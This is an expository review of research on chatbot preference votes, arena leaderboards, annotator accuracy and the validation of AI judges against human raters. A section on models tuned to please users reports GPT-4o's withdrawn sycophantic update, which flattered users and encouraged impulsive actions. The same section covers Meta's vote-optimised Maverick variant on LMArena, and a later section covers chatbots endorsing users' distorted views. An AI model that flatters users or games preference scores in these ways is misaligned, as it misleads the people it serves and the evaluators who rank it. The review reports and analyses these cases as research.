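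The link between length and winning is also stronger among shorter answers, where one standard deviation more length goes with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. One would expect this difference if many short answers leave out something useful. Bold text goes with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds in conversations with follow-up questions. Perhaps people who have seen more of a chatbot's answers rely less on visual cues, but visitors choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

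### Whether adjusted rankings are closer to capability

Small effects on single votes can change a model's rank a lot, because many models have nearly equal ratings. The full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

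Someone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model may see those changes as corrections. To get independent evidence, *What Wins a Vote?* compared the rankings with tests that don't use human preferences. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. It fell to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests that had enough matching models, and the full adjustment lowered it with six of them.

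None of the decreases from the formatting adjustment was statistically clear, and some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, were missing from the main comparison. Still, if style were unrelated to ability, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to the test results. The findings suggest that an arena's adjusted ranking measures something different from its raw one, and *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both.

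### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are useful to study because researchers can check whether they support the claims they accompany. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with one standard deviation more citations had about a 55% chance of winning (coefficient 0.209), while those with one standard deviation more length had about a 58% chance (coefficient 0.334).

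For roughly 800 conversations, an AI system split the answers into claims and compared each one with the web page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Visitors apparently gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant source as for one that supported the claim, probably because few of them opened the links. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground, so the coefficients don't prove that the citations themselves persuaded anyone.

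Other results suggest that voters can be more discerning. The length coefficient for simple factual questions was less than half the coefficient for all questions, so people seem to want less text when they need only a date or a name. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this partly to Wikipedia's broad articles being a poor source for current news.

The researchers also entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but visitors preferred the one with search for factual questions. Because visitors couldn't see the citations, they were probably responding to more precise or current information.

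To test whether people were voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original visitor 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least 9 points. Random votes would agree 50% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.36. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement because only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted from it.

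### When the longer answer wins 72% of votes

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same unfinished NVIDIA language model into a chatbot. Visitors at a research conference and online then compared the ten chatbots. The comparison also included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own finished version of the model, as a reference.

The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner and answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But some of the short answers were probably inadequate. The lowest-rated chatbot, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, gave answers shorter than 150 characters 21% of the time.

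The researchers held a second round of voting after the agents had trained their chatbots further. They calculated style coefficients for each round and compared them with the ones Arena published in 2024:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
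| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Bold text seems to matter in the first round but not in the second. Voters' tastes probably didn't change that much within two weeks. With only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, it is hard to separate the effects of features that usually appear together. For example, the 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37.

The ratings agreed with some benchmarks far better than with others. Their correlation was 0.95 with WildBench and 0.85 with Arena-Hard, which both use an AI model to judge chat answers. It was 0.77 with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but only 0.10 and −0.30 with two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT. With only ten chatbots, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with median answer length, higher than with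 most of the benchmarks.

The chatbot with the best AIME score came eighth in the human ratings. It reasoned at great length before answering, which helped with competition problems but hurt in conversation. In 8.6% of its answers, it reached its length limit and had to be asked for a final answer. Visitors saw only the short or rushed answer that followed the reasoning.

Before the second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots then moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in style-adjusted rating. The DeepSeek-trained one narrowed its gap from 207 points to 35 while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words), but another chatbot gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the chatbots that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most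 on benchmarks.

People can still prefer one of two chatbots that tie after style adjustment. The chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained tied with NVIDIA Instruct in both rounds after this adjustment. But in 65 additional direct comparisons, some with web search, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the Astra-trained chatbot won 18.

### What accuracy is worth to voters

None of these coefficients includes whether an answer was right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, made an early attempt to include it. They had GPT-4-Turbo label answers from Chatbot Arena for 29 properties, including minor, moderate and severe errors, and compared the preferences of human voters with those of 32 AI models. With everything else equal, an answer with fewer errors of each kind had the following chance of being preferred:

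| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |

People were thus less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo and almost indifferent to the smaller ones. But the comparison favoured GPT-4-Turbo because it had labelled the errors itself. If it mislabelled a true statement as an error, it could also vote against the answer for the same mistaken reason.

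Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much larger set of about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena, cast in 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a score of 0 or 1 means that the answer is fundamentally wrong. The researchers then modelled the value of an answer to a voter as

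value = style + model − w × L(s).

Style is the combined value to that voter of 13 features, such as length, tables and emoji. The model term covers whatever else people like about a particular chatbot. L(s) is the loss from an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and w is the weight the voter gives to accuracy, with an average of 1. The difference between two answers' values gives each answer's probability of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

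The estimated loss is 0.29 for a score of 7, 1.3 for a score of 3 and 5.2 for a score of 0. A one-standard-deviation increase in length, which makes an answer roughly three times as long, is worth 0.39. For an average voter who doesn't reject both answers, these figures give:

| Comparison | More accurate answer wins |
|---|---|
| 10 against 7, same length | 57% |
| 7 against 3, same length | 73% |
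| 10 against 7, with the 7 one standard deviation longer | 48% |
| 7 against 3, with the 3 one standard deviation longer | 65% |

Length can make up for a small error but usually not for a serious one. Accuracy was the most valuable attribute overall, but it mattered less for questions whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. For those questions, a perfect answer would beat one that scored 7 only 54% of the time.

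Voters also differed widely in how much they valued accuracy. In the model, an estimated 16% gave it no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. A version without that assumption fits the votes about as well, and in it 10% of voters mildly prefer inaccurate answers. A version with three types of voter fits somewhat better. In that version, 17% care about accuracy more than five times as much as the average voter, and 35% hardly care.

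As in the 2023 experiments, though, a small weight for accuracy may mean that people didn't notice errors, not that they didn't mind them. The AI judge also makes mistakes. A second judge put 81% of answers in the same broad group (low, middling or high), but agreed on only 46% of those the first judge had rated middling. Random mistakes would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

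Tastes in style varied even more. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of voters prefer the same answer without one. 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. In simulations based on these estimates, 53% of users would be better off with a model other than the one that suits the average user. But Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so some of this variation may come from the same people wanting different things on different days.

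### Two models tuned to please users

Li and colleagues also found that when a question expressed an opinion, voters liked support for that opinion more than any other property of a response. A company that trains a model on what users like may therefore produce one that flatters them, and OpenAI released such a model in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version before release, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' results.

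OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer immediately after reading it, and a person may enjoy praise for a business plan but regret it a month later. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. The company now says it will block a release over concerns about this kind of behavior even when user tests look good.

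Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the models Scout and Maverick on April 5, 2025. In a launch message quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that differed from the version people could download. LMArena replied, in a statement Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports, citing a social media post, that this version came 32nd.

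Both versions had the same name, so the difference in their ratings gives some idea of how much a developer can gain by training for votes. People who mainly want a pleasant conversation may have been right to prefer the experimental version, so the difference doesn't show that it was worse for everyone. The problem was that customers couldn't get the version that received the score.

Companies can also improve their scores by testing several versions and publishing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions at once without having to publish them all, and that Meta did so shortly before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, even if the company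 has done nothing to please voters. Adjusting ratings for length and formatting doesn't correct this error or remove the effect of flattery.

### Volunteers and paid annotators

Visitors to a comparison site know why they asked a question, so they can judge whether an answer helps. If someone asks about a snake plant because a cat has chewed it, an answer about watering is useless, but a paid annotator who sees only the question might give it the top score. Visitors also ask about whatever they need that day. In Search Arena, only 19.3% of questions were simple requests for facts. Developers often build tests of search systems entirely from such questions.

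Visitors to public comparison sites often ask questions because they don't know the answers, which makes them poor judges of whether a response is correct. They aren't paid to look it up, but paid crowdworkers told to check facts also missed most factual errors in confident answers. Visitors also decide for themselves what matters, while annotators with a rubric apply the company's priorities. Rubrics are therefore better for measuring one defined quality and worse for finding out what users want.

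Volunteers choose whether to vote as well as what to ask. Search Arena collected about one vote for every two conversations, and people may be more likely to vote when an answer especially pleases or annoys them. Some votes are careless. Huang and colleagues discarded 23% of the ordinary votes in their first round, mainly because voters had not taken long enough to read both answers. The remaining voters passed nearly all the attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic.

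Each question on Arena normally gets a single vote, so researchers can't calculate agreement between voters or check whether the same person would choose the same answer again. Compar:IA's public data don't identify voters, so one person could cast many votes without anyone knowing, and the published margins of error may be too small. A company with paid annotators can have several people judge every item and repeat some items later. It could also ask volunteers to add a sentence about what they wanted, then give the annotators that sentence along with the question.

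## Preference scores compared with checked correctness

To find out how often people prefer a wrong answer, researchers need both people's preferences and a separate check of whether the same responses are correct. Their checks have included asking experts, planting errors themselves and using an AI model.

### Judging correctness first

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, set out to test AI judges on answers to questions about images. They needed pairs of responses for which people had already settled which one was better. For open-ended requests, such as describing a photo or writing a fairy tale based on a painting, they gave each prompt to two of six models. Three annotators then answered three questions:

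1. Is the first response correct?
2. Is the second response correct?
3. Which response is better, or are they about equal?

If the majority of annotators considered only one response correct, that response counted as the better one. Preference decided the pair only if both responses were correct or both were wrong. The researchers dropped pairs when the annotators' preferences were tied or split three ways. Preference decided 654 of the 1,277 open-ended pairs that remained, or about half.

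In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged points that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore told them to look only for major errors, including major omissions. A caption that says only "this is a photo of a person" would fail, even if true. The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%, compared with the 25% expected if each had decided by coin toss.

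For preferences, the "rate of non-disagreement", which the researchers don't define, rose from 63% to 75%. It may mean that no two of the three annotators picked opposite sides, which would happen 56% of the time if they chose at random and used all three options equally often. It probably doesn't mean that at least two annotators gave the same answer, because random choices among three options would produce that at least 78% of the time.

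The new instructions also changed what "correct" meant. A response could pass with a minor false detail or fail for leaving out something important, even if everything it said was accurate, so the label partly measures completeness. The published instructions also mistakenly define a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning", which describes a good response.

Asking about correctness first makes annotators look for errors before they give an overall verdict, which should reduce the halo effect. It also stops an attractive style from outweighing a major error. But the check also influences the preference, because someone who has just marked a response as wrong will probably reject it. The researchers don't report how often annotators preferred the wrong response in the 623 pairs with only one correct response, which would have tested how well preference tracks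 correctness.

Specialists paid $250 an hour checked responses that had reached the right final answer to exam questions and mathematics problems. They found flawed reasoning in 40% of the samples. Checking only the final answers against a key would have missed these flaws.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit with similar priorities. Annotators compared two responses and used length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. They also saw a reference answer, so they had less need to research the subject. The tie-breaking rule could change a ranking like Kuaishou's for video, where the overall leader came second on correctness.

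### Planted errors and real conversations

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added errors to answers themselves so that they knew which of two answers was less accurate. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers, mostly about five sentences long, to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three facts in one answer, such as a name, number or date, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. The two answers were therefore similar in style and quality.

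Three non-expert annotators called a tie 18% of the time on average. When they chose an answer, they picked the more accurate one 76.8% of the time, so about 63% of all judgements favored the more accurate answer and 19% favored the one with planted errors. In one example, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine stories in the first answer and eight in the second. Both numbers look plausible to someone who doesn't know the tower.

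Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what participants in the PRISM study had said they wanted from a chatbot. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other quality reached 25%. The researchers then randomly sampled 50 PRISM conversations and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale identified 12 responses with factual claims, and 9 contained at least one error. The sample is tiny, so the 95% interval for the share with errors runs from about 47% to 91%. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't state how often users had a choice between options with different numbers of errors, so these cases can't be turned into a rate.

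The sample is more useful for showing what the errors looked like. Most were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles credited to real authors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, studied ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. They told annotators which meaning the user intended and asked them to compare two final answers. The annotators rated the answers equal in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their preference matched a correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%).

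However, GPT-4o-mini produced that score by comparing each answer with a reference. The model was also instructed to reward extra depth, so the score doesn't measure correctness alone. Some of the 16 mismatches may be the model's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

In a separate task, annotators judged whether an answer would have satisfied the user. They accepted ten answers that a model playing the user had rejected. Six of the ten conflicted with the intended meaning, even though the annotators could see it.

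### Medical advice

Correctness is easier to judge in medicine, because clinical guidelines can settle which of two treatments is right. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) worked with two physicians to write pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but only one recommended treatment that followed the guidelines. The other recommended antibiotics, an antidiarrheal drug or an injection, treatments that are common in India but were inappropriate for that patient.

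The researchers showed all three pairs to 100 people at a campus in Bangalore and asked whose advice they would accept. They then showed a new group of 100 the same inappropriate advice beside the correct advice with a short note added. The note in the toddler's case explained that antidiarrheal drugs work quickly but aren't recommended for children under two.

| Participants | Chose the correct advice at least twice out of three |
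|---|---|
| No note, school education only | 28% |
| No note, university degree | 64% |
| No note, everyone | 46% |
| With the note, everyone | 85% |

When the correct advice had no note, 54 out of 100 people rejected it, which is too close to half to establish Raghunath and colleagues' conclusion that most users do so. The difference between the education groups is much clearer. A company could get opposite results from the same two chatbots by recruiting different annotators.

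People who chose the inappropriate treatment often said that a consultation should end with a prescription, or that their own doctor always gave antibiotics. Some also described the chatbot that recommended it as smarter or more empathetic, although the two chatbots were otherwise equivalent. This resembles the halo effect, with agreement about the treatment improving people's impression of the chatbot's other qualities.

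Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, tested whether people recognize bad advice when they see only one answer to a question. They showed 115 adults, mostly in Europe, 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Between 11% and 36% agreed that each of the five inaccurate answers was accurate, and another 11% to 31% were neutral. Participants did worst on advice about a headache with visual disturbance. More of them, 62% to 87%, agreed that the accurate answers were accurate. However, the researchers themselves labelled the answers, without having a clinician check them.

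Doctors can be much better judges, at least when one answer is far worse. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 real questions about medication that clinicians had sent to a German hospital's drug information center. Three doctors compared the center's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's, without being told which was which. Each preferred the center's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and the three doctors also co-wrote the study.

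These doctors could recognize the better answer, but even they agreed poorly on which answers contained factual errors (Krippendorff's alpha 0.486). A near-unanimous preference is therefore weak evidence that annotators found the same errors, or found every error.

Comparable figures for law and programming are harder to find. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the document of lower intended quality in about a third of comparisons, but a document's intended quality doesn't show whether it contains legal errors. Code is easier to check because anyone with suitable tests can run it. Findeis and colleagues warn that without such tests, an annotator who doesn't understand the programming language may judge the code by its style.

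### Emotional support

Some important qualities of a response can't be checked by looking up a fact. Suppose a user writes that a friend canceled dinner because she doesn't care about them. A chatbot can comfort the user without agreeing with that explanation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call such agreement "endorsement" and worry that it may strengthen an interpretation that is making someone miserable.

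In one study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. AI judges rated the friend and therapist versions as more soothing than the ordinary one. The friend version endorsed the poster's view more and offered fewer alternative interpretations, while the therapist version did the opposite.

In a smaller test with 90 of these replies, 94 adults without clinical training rated the three versions about equally helpful: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the ordinary version. They also marked where endorsement and the other behaviors occurred, using definitions they were given. Two people with clinical training did the same for 60 of the replies. Of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked, a majority of the untrained raters also marked 18 (60%, 95% interval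 42% to 75%).

However, the trained raters are a less reliable standard than a clinical guideline. Their weighted kappa for agreement on the degree of endorsement was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The untrained raters' average scores agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because averages contain less noise than individual scores, but they make it hard to argue that only experts can recognize endorsement.

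Chi and colleagues also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and sometimes the user is right that a friend behaved badly. The helpfulness ratings are still a poor way to monitor endorsement, because a developer could change how often a chatbot takes the user's side without seeing any change in the average rating.

### Why people choose the wrong answer

Checking whether two answers are correct takes far longer than choosing between them. If each answer contains ten factual claims and an annotator spends one minute checking each claim, a single comparison takes 20 minutes. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiments typically spent less than three minutes. At 20 minutes per item, comparing two models on a benchmark of 1,025 items, the size of Ant Group's, would cost about $256,000 if three specialists checked each item at $250 an hour each.

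Annotators also need to know when to doubt an answer. In the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong, while those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate. People who said they were familiar with the topic were less accurate. Asking annotators what they know is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on answers with known errors.

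Small errors are easy to miss because the rest of the answer can stay the same. An explanation of a tower's architecture is just as clear whether it says the tower has eight stories or nine. Readers notice style immediately, however. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with notes written by a person and by an AI model, but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this preference to the AI's style and structure.

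People may also have good reasons to accept an error. A traveler to Pisa might prefer an answer that gives useful advice on tickets but gets the tower's number of stories wrong over a correct answer with no advice. People who ask for truth don't all mean the same thing. Some PRISM participants wanted facts backed by expert consensus, while others asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular.

To find out why annotators preferred a less accurate answer, a developer can tell them about its errors and let them choose again. Those who switch to the more accurate answer had probably missed the errors or underestimated them, while those who keep their first choice value something else more. The notes in the Indian experiment served a similar purpose, though different people saw the advice with and without them. A much higher share chose the correct advice when they had the notes, which suggests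 that many people would reject the inappropriate treatment once they knew what was wrong with it.

### Whether preference and correctness usually agree

A defender of preference scores could reply that these are exceptions, and that people usually prefer the correct answer. In most of these comparisons they did:

| Comparison | Who judged | Sided with the more correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's answer against ChatGPT 3.5 | Three doctors | 97–100% |
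| Original answer against one with planted errors | Non-experts | 77%, excluding ties |
| Answers scored by GPT-4o-mini | University members | 72%, excluding ties |
| Correct against popular but inappropriate treatment | Campus staff | 46% |
| The same, with a note on the correct treatment | Campus staff | 85% |

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, also offers some support for the reply that liking a detailed answer doesn't have to mean accepting a wrong one. Patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, and clinicians who checked such answers found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors.

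But the agreement is highest when one answer is much better and the judges can tell. In Arena votes, serious errors also hurt an answer far more than minor ones. In the Indian experiment, a medically important difference had little effect on people who didn't recognize it. Developers mostly use preference benchmarks to compare models of similar quality, whose errors are likely to be fewer and harder to see.

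The result also depends on how many prompts are about facts. Suppose model X answers 90% of factual questions correctly and model Y answers 80%, with independent errors and equally appealing styles. X alone is right on 18% of the questions, and Y alone on 8%. If annotators behave like those who saw the planted errors, and a tie counts as half a win, a correct answer has a 72% win rate against a wrong one. X's win rate on factual questions is then

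0.5 + (0.18 − 0.08) × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.522.

X's ten-point lead in accuracy gives it a win rate of 52.2% on prompts that lead to factual claims. If only 24% of prompts do, as in the sample of 50 PRISM conversations, and the models tie on the rest, X's overall win rate is 50.5%. Y would have the higher overall win rate if it won 51% of the other prompts, perhaps because of a slightly friendlier tone.

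Even without such a difference in tone, a developer would need about 34,000 comparisons before X's lead exceeded the margin of error. If all the questions were factual, about 2,000 would be enough. Checking both models' answers to about 100 questions for correctness would reveal the ten-point difference.

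## Model judges validated against human raters

Because human scoring is slow and expensive, many small benchmarks now use a model judge to score responses and use people only to validate the judge. The developers have several people and the judge score the same sample of responses, then measure how well the people agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with the people. If the two figures are close, they conclude that the judge is about as good as another person and let it score the remaining responses.

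### The validation of MultiVox

*MULTIVOX* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025) followed this procedure for a benchmark of 1,000 spoken questions about images and videos. The right answer depends partly on how the speaker sounds. Someone in a library who asks "Am I being too loud?" should get reassurance if they whispered, but perhaps not if they used a normal voice. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5, using an expert's reference answer and a note on which cues matter.

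In a study by Selvakumar and colleagues, three experts and a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same 300 question-answer pairs. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 between experts and 0.78 between the experts and the judge. The judge's scores were within one point of the experts' in 92% of cases. The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with the experts almost as consistently as the experts agreed with one another.

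This is a good result, but weaker evidence than it seems. If all five scores were about equally common, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured one. "Within one point" is also a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that gave every response a 3 would meet it whenever the human score was 2, 3 or 4.

The three experts came from the panel that had written the questions and reference answers, and the judge read those answers before scoring. Their agreement with the judge therefore mainly shows that it can apply the panel's answers, not that it treats all models equally. A judge could overrate one model by 0.12 points, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.56) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.44) on this benchmark, with little effect on kappa.

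It is also unclear whether the 0.78 comes from comparing the judge with individual experts or with their average score, so it may not be comparable to the 0.82.

### Why a majority is an easier target

Suppose three raters mark answers as correct or wrong, and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

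Two of these raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Now add a judge that is also right 75% of the time:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater and another | 62.5% |
| Judge and one rater | 62.5% |
| Judge and the majority of three raters | 67.2% |
| One rater and a majority that includes their own vote | 81.3% |

The judge is exactly as accurate as a rater, but it seems almost five points better when it is compared with the majority of raters. Even a judge that was right only 68% of the time would agree with the majority 62.5% of the time and appear as accurate as the raters. The last row shows the opposite mistake. Comparing each rater with a majority that includes that rater makes the raters look much better than an equally accurate judge.

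Averaging the human ratings likewise raises a judge's correlation with them. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores correlated more strongly with the mean of 16 experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. But if any two experts' scores correlate at 0.40, a similar seventeenth expert's scores would correlate with the mean of the other 16 at about 0.60. Correlation also doesn't measure how harsh a judge is. On one dimension, the judge's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.70, although its average score was 3.50 and theirs was 4.59.

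*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that comparing models with the majority of three human coders, instead of with each coder separately, raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. The gain is probably smaller when people agree as closely as the MultiVox experts did. If the judge's kappa of 0.78 measured its agreement with the experts' average, and we treat the kappas as correlations, its agreement with a single expert would be about 0.73.

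*MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for models that read images, shows the same gap. Four students and OpenAI's GPT-4V compared pairs of answers on 252 items. GPT-4V agreed with the students' majority 88% of the time, but with individual students only 77% to 87% of the time, averaging 83%. Many of the pairs may have been easy to judge, because the 21 models in the benchmark had win rates of 3% to 83% against the same opponent. GPT-4V also had one to three criteria written for each question. Without them, its agreement with the majority fell to 83%.

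In their more recent persuasiveness study, Bamberger and colleagues compared a judge's 72% agreement with the majority to the 56% agreement between two people.

### Fairer tests

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one human annotator at a time and measure how well that person and the model judge each match the remaining annotators on each item. The judge passes if it does as well as at least half of the people, with a small allowance because it is cheaper. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with at least one prompt.

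This test needs the same people to label every item. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement. They replace one of three human labels on each item with the judge's label and recalculate alpha, repeating this on many random resamples of the data. A judge passes if the researchers can be confident that it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

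Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompts, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness or loneliness. Human labels for loneliness had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 when the best judge's label replaced one of the three human labels.

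One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random labels can pass when the human alpha is below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

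*Beyond correlation* (2024) explains why noisy labels make a judge look better than it is. When two people disagree about an item, the judge's label matches one of them or neither, so the judge can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Judges' weaknesses were more visible on items that people labeled consistently. Developers should therefore report a judge's results separately for items on which all human raters agreed.

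### Judges that agree with themselves

Tiwari's nine annotators agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the human scores can explain very little of a judge's disagreement with them. They scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two small models that can run on a local computer then scored each response three times:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
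| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but the less accurate. Consistency alone does not make a judge useful, since one that gave every response a 70 would be perfectly consistent but could not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

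The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either judge's correlation with human ratings, which suggests that the judges shared some errors. Both matched human ratings best on factual questions (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68) and poorly on writing (0.16 and 0.13) and reasoning (0.08 and 0.13), though each category had only 60 responses.

The judges were small and old by 2026 standards, and a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters wrote all the responses. These correlations are therefore a poor guide to how well a leading model's ratings would correlate with human ratings of answers from current chatbots.

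### Differences in taste

A judge can also disagree with people because it values different things. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimated these differences for six judges, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions and 2,780 rated responses from another benchmark. Their model is

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

γ is zero for a feature that the judge and people value equally, negative for one that people value more, and positive for one that the judge values more.

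On the Arena questions, all six judges valued length less than people did, with γ between −0.54 and −2.05. They also valued creativity and engaging writing less (−0.32 to −1.27) and bold text more (0.25 to 0.77). GPT-4.1, the strongest of the six, had the smallest gap on all three. The researchers found no significant gaps on technical questions, but splitting the questions into two groups left less data for detecting them.

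The result for length is surprising because many developers correct judges for favoring long answers. A judge may well favor them, but people in this study did so even more, so correcting only the judge would move its preferences further from theirs. Whether that is bad depends on the benchmark's purpose. For example, a judge that copied the lawyers' choices between legal documents would also copy their apparent bias toward length. The γ values are only associations.

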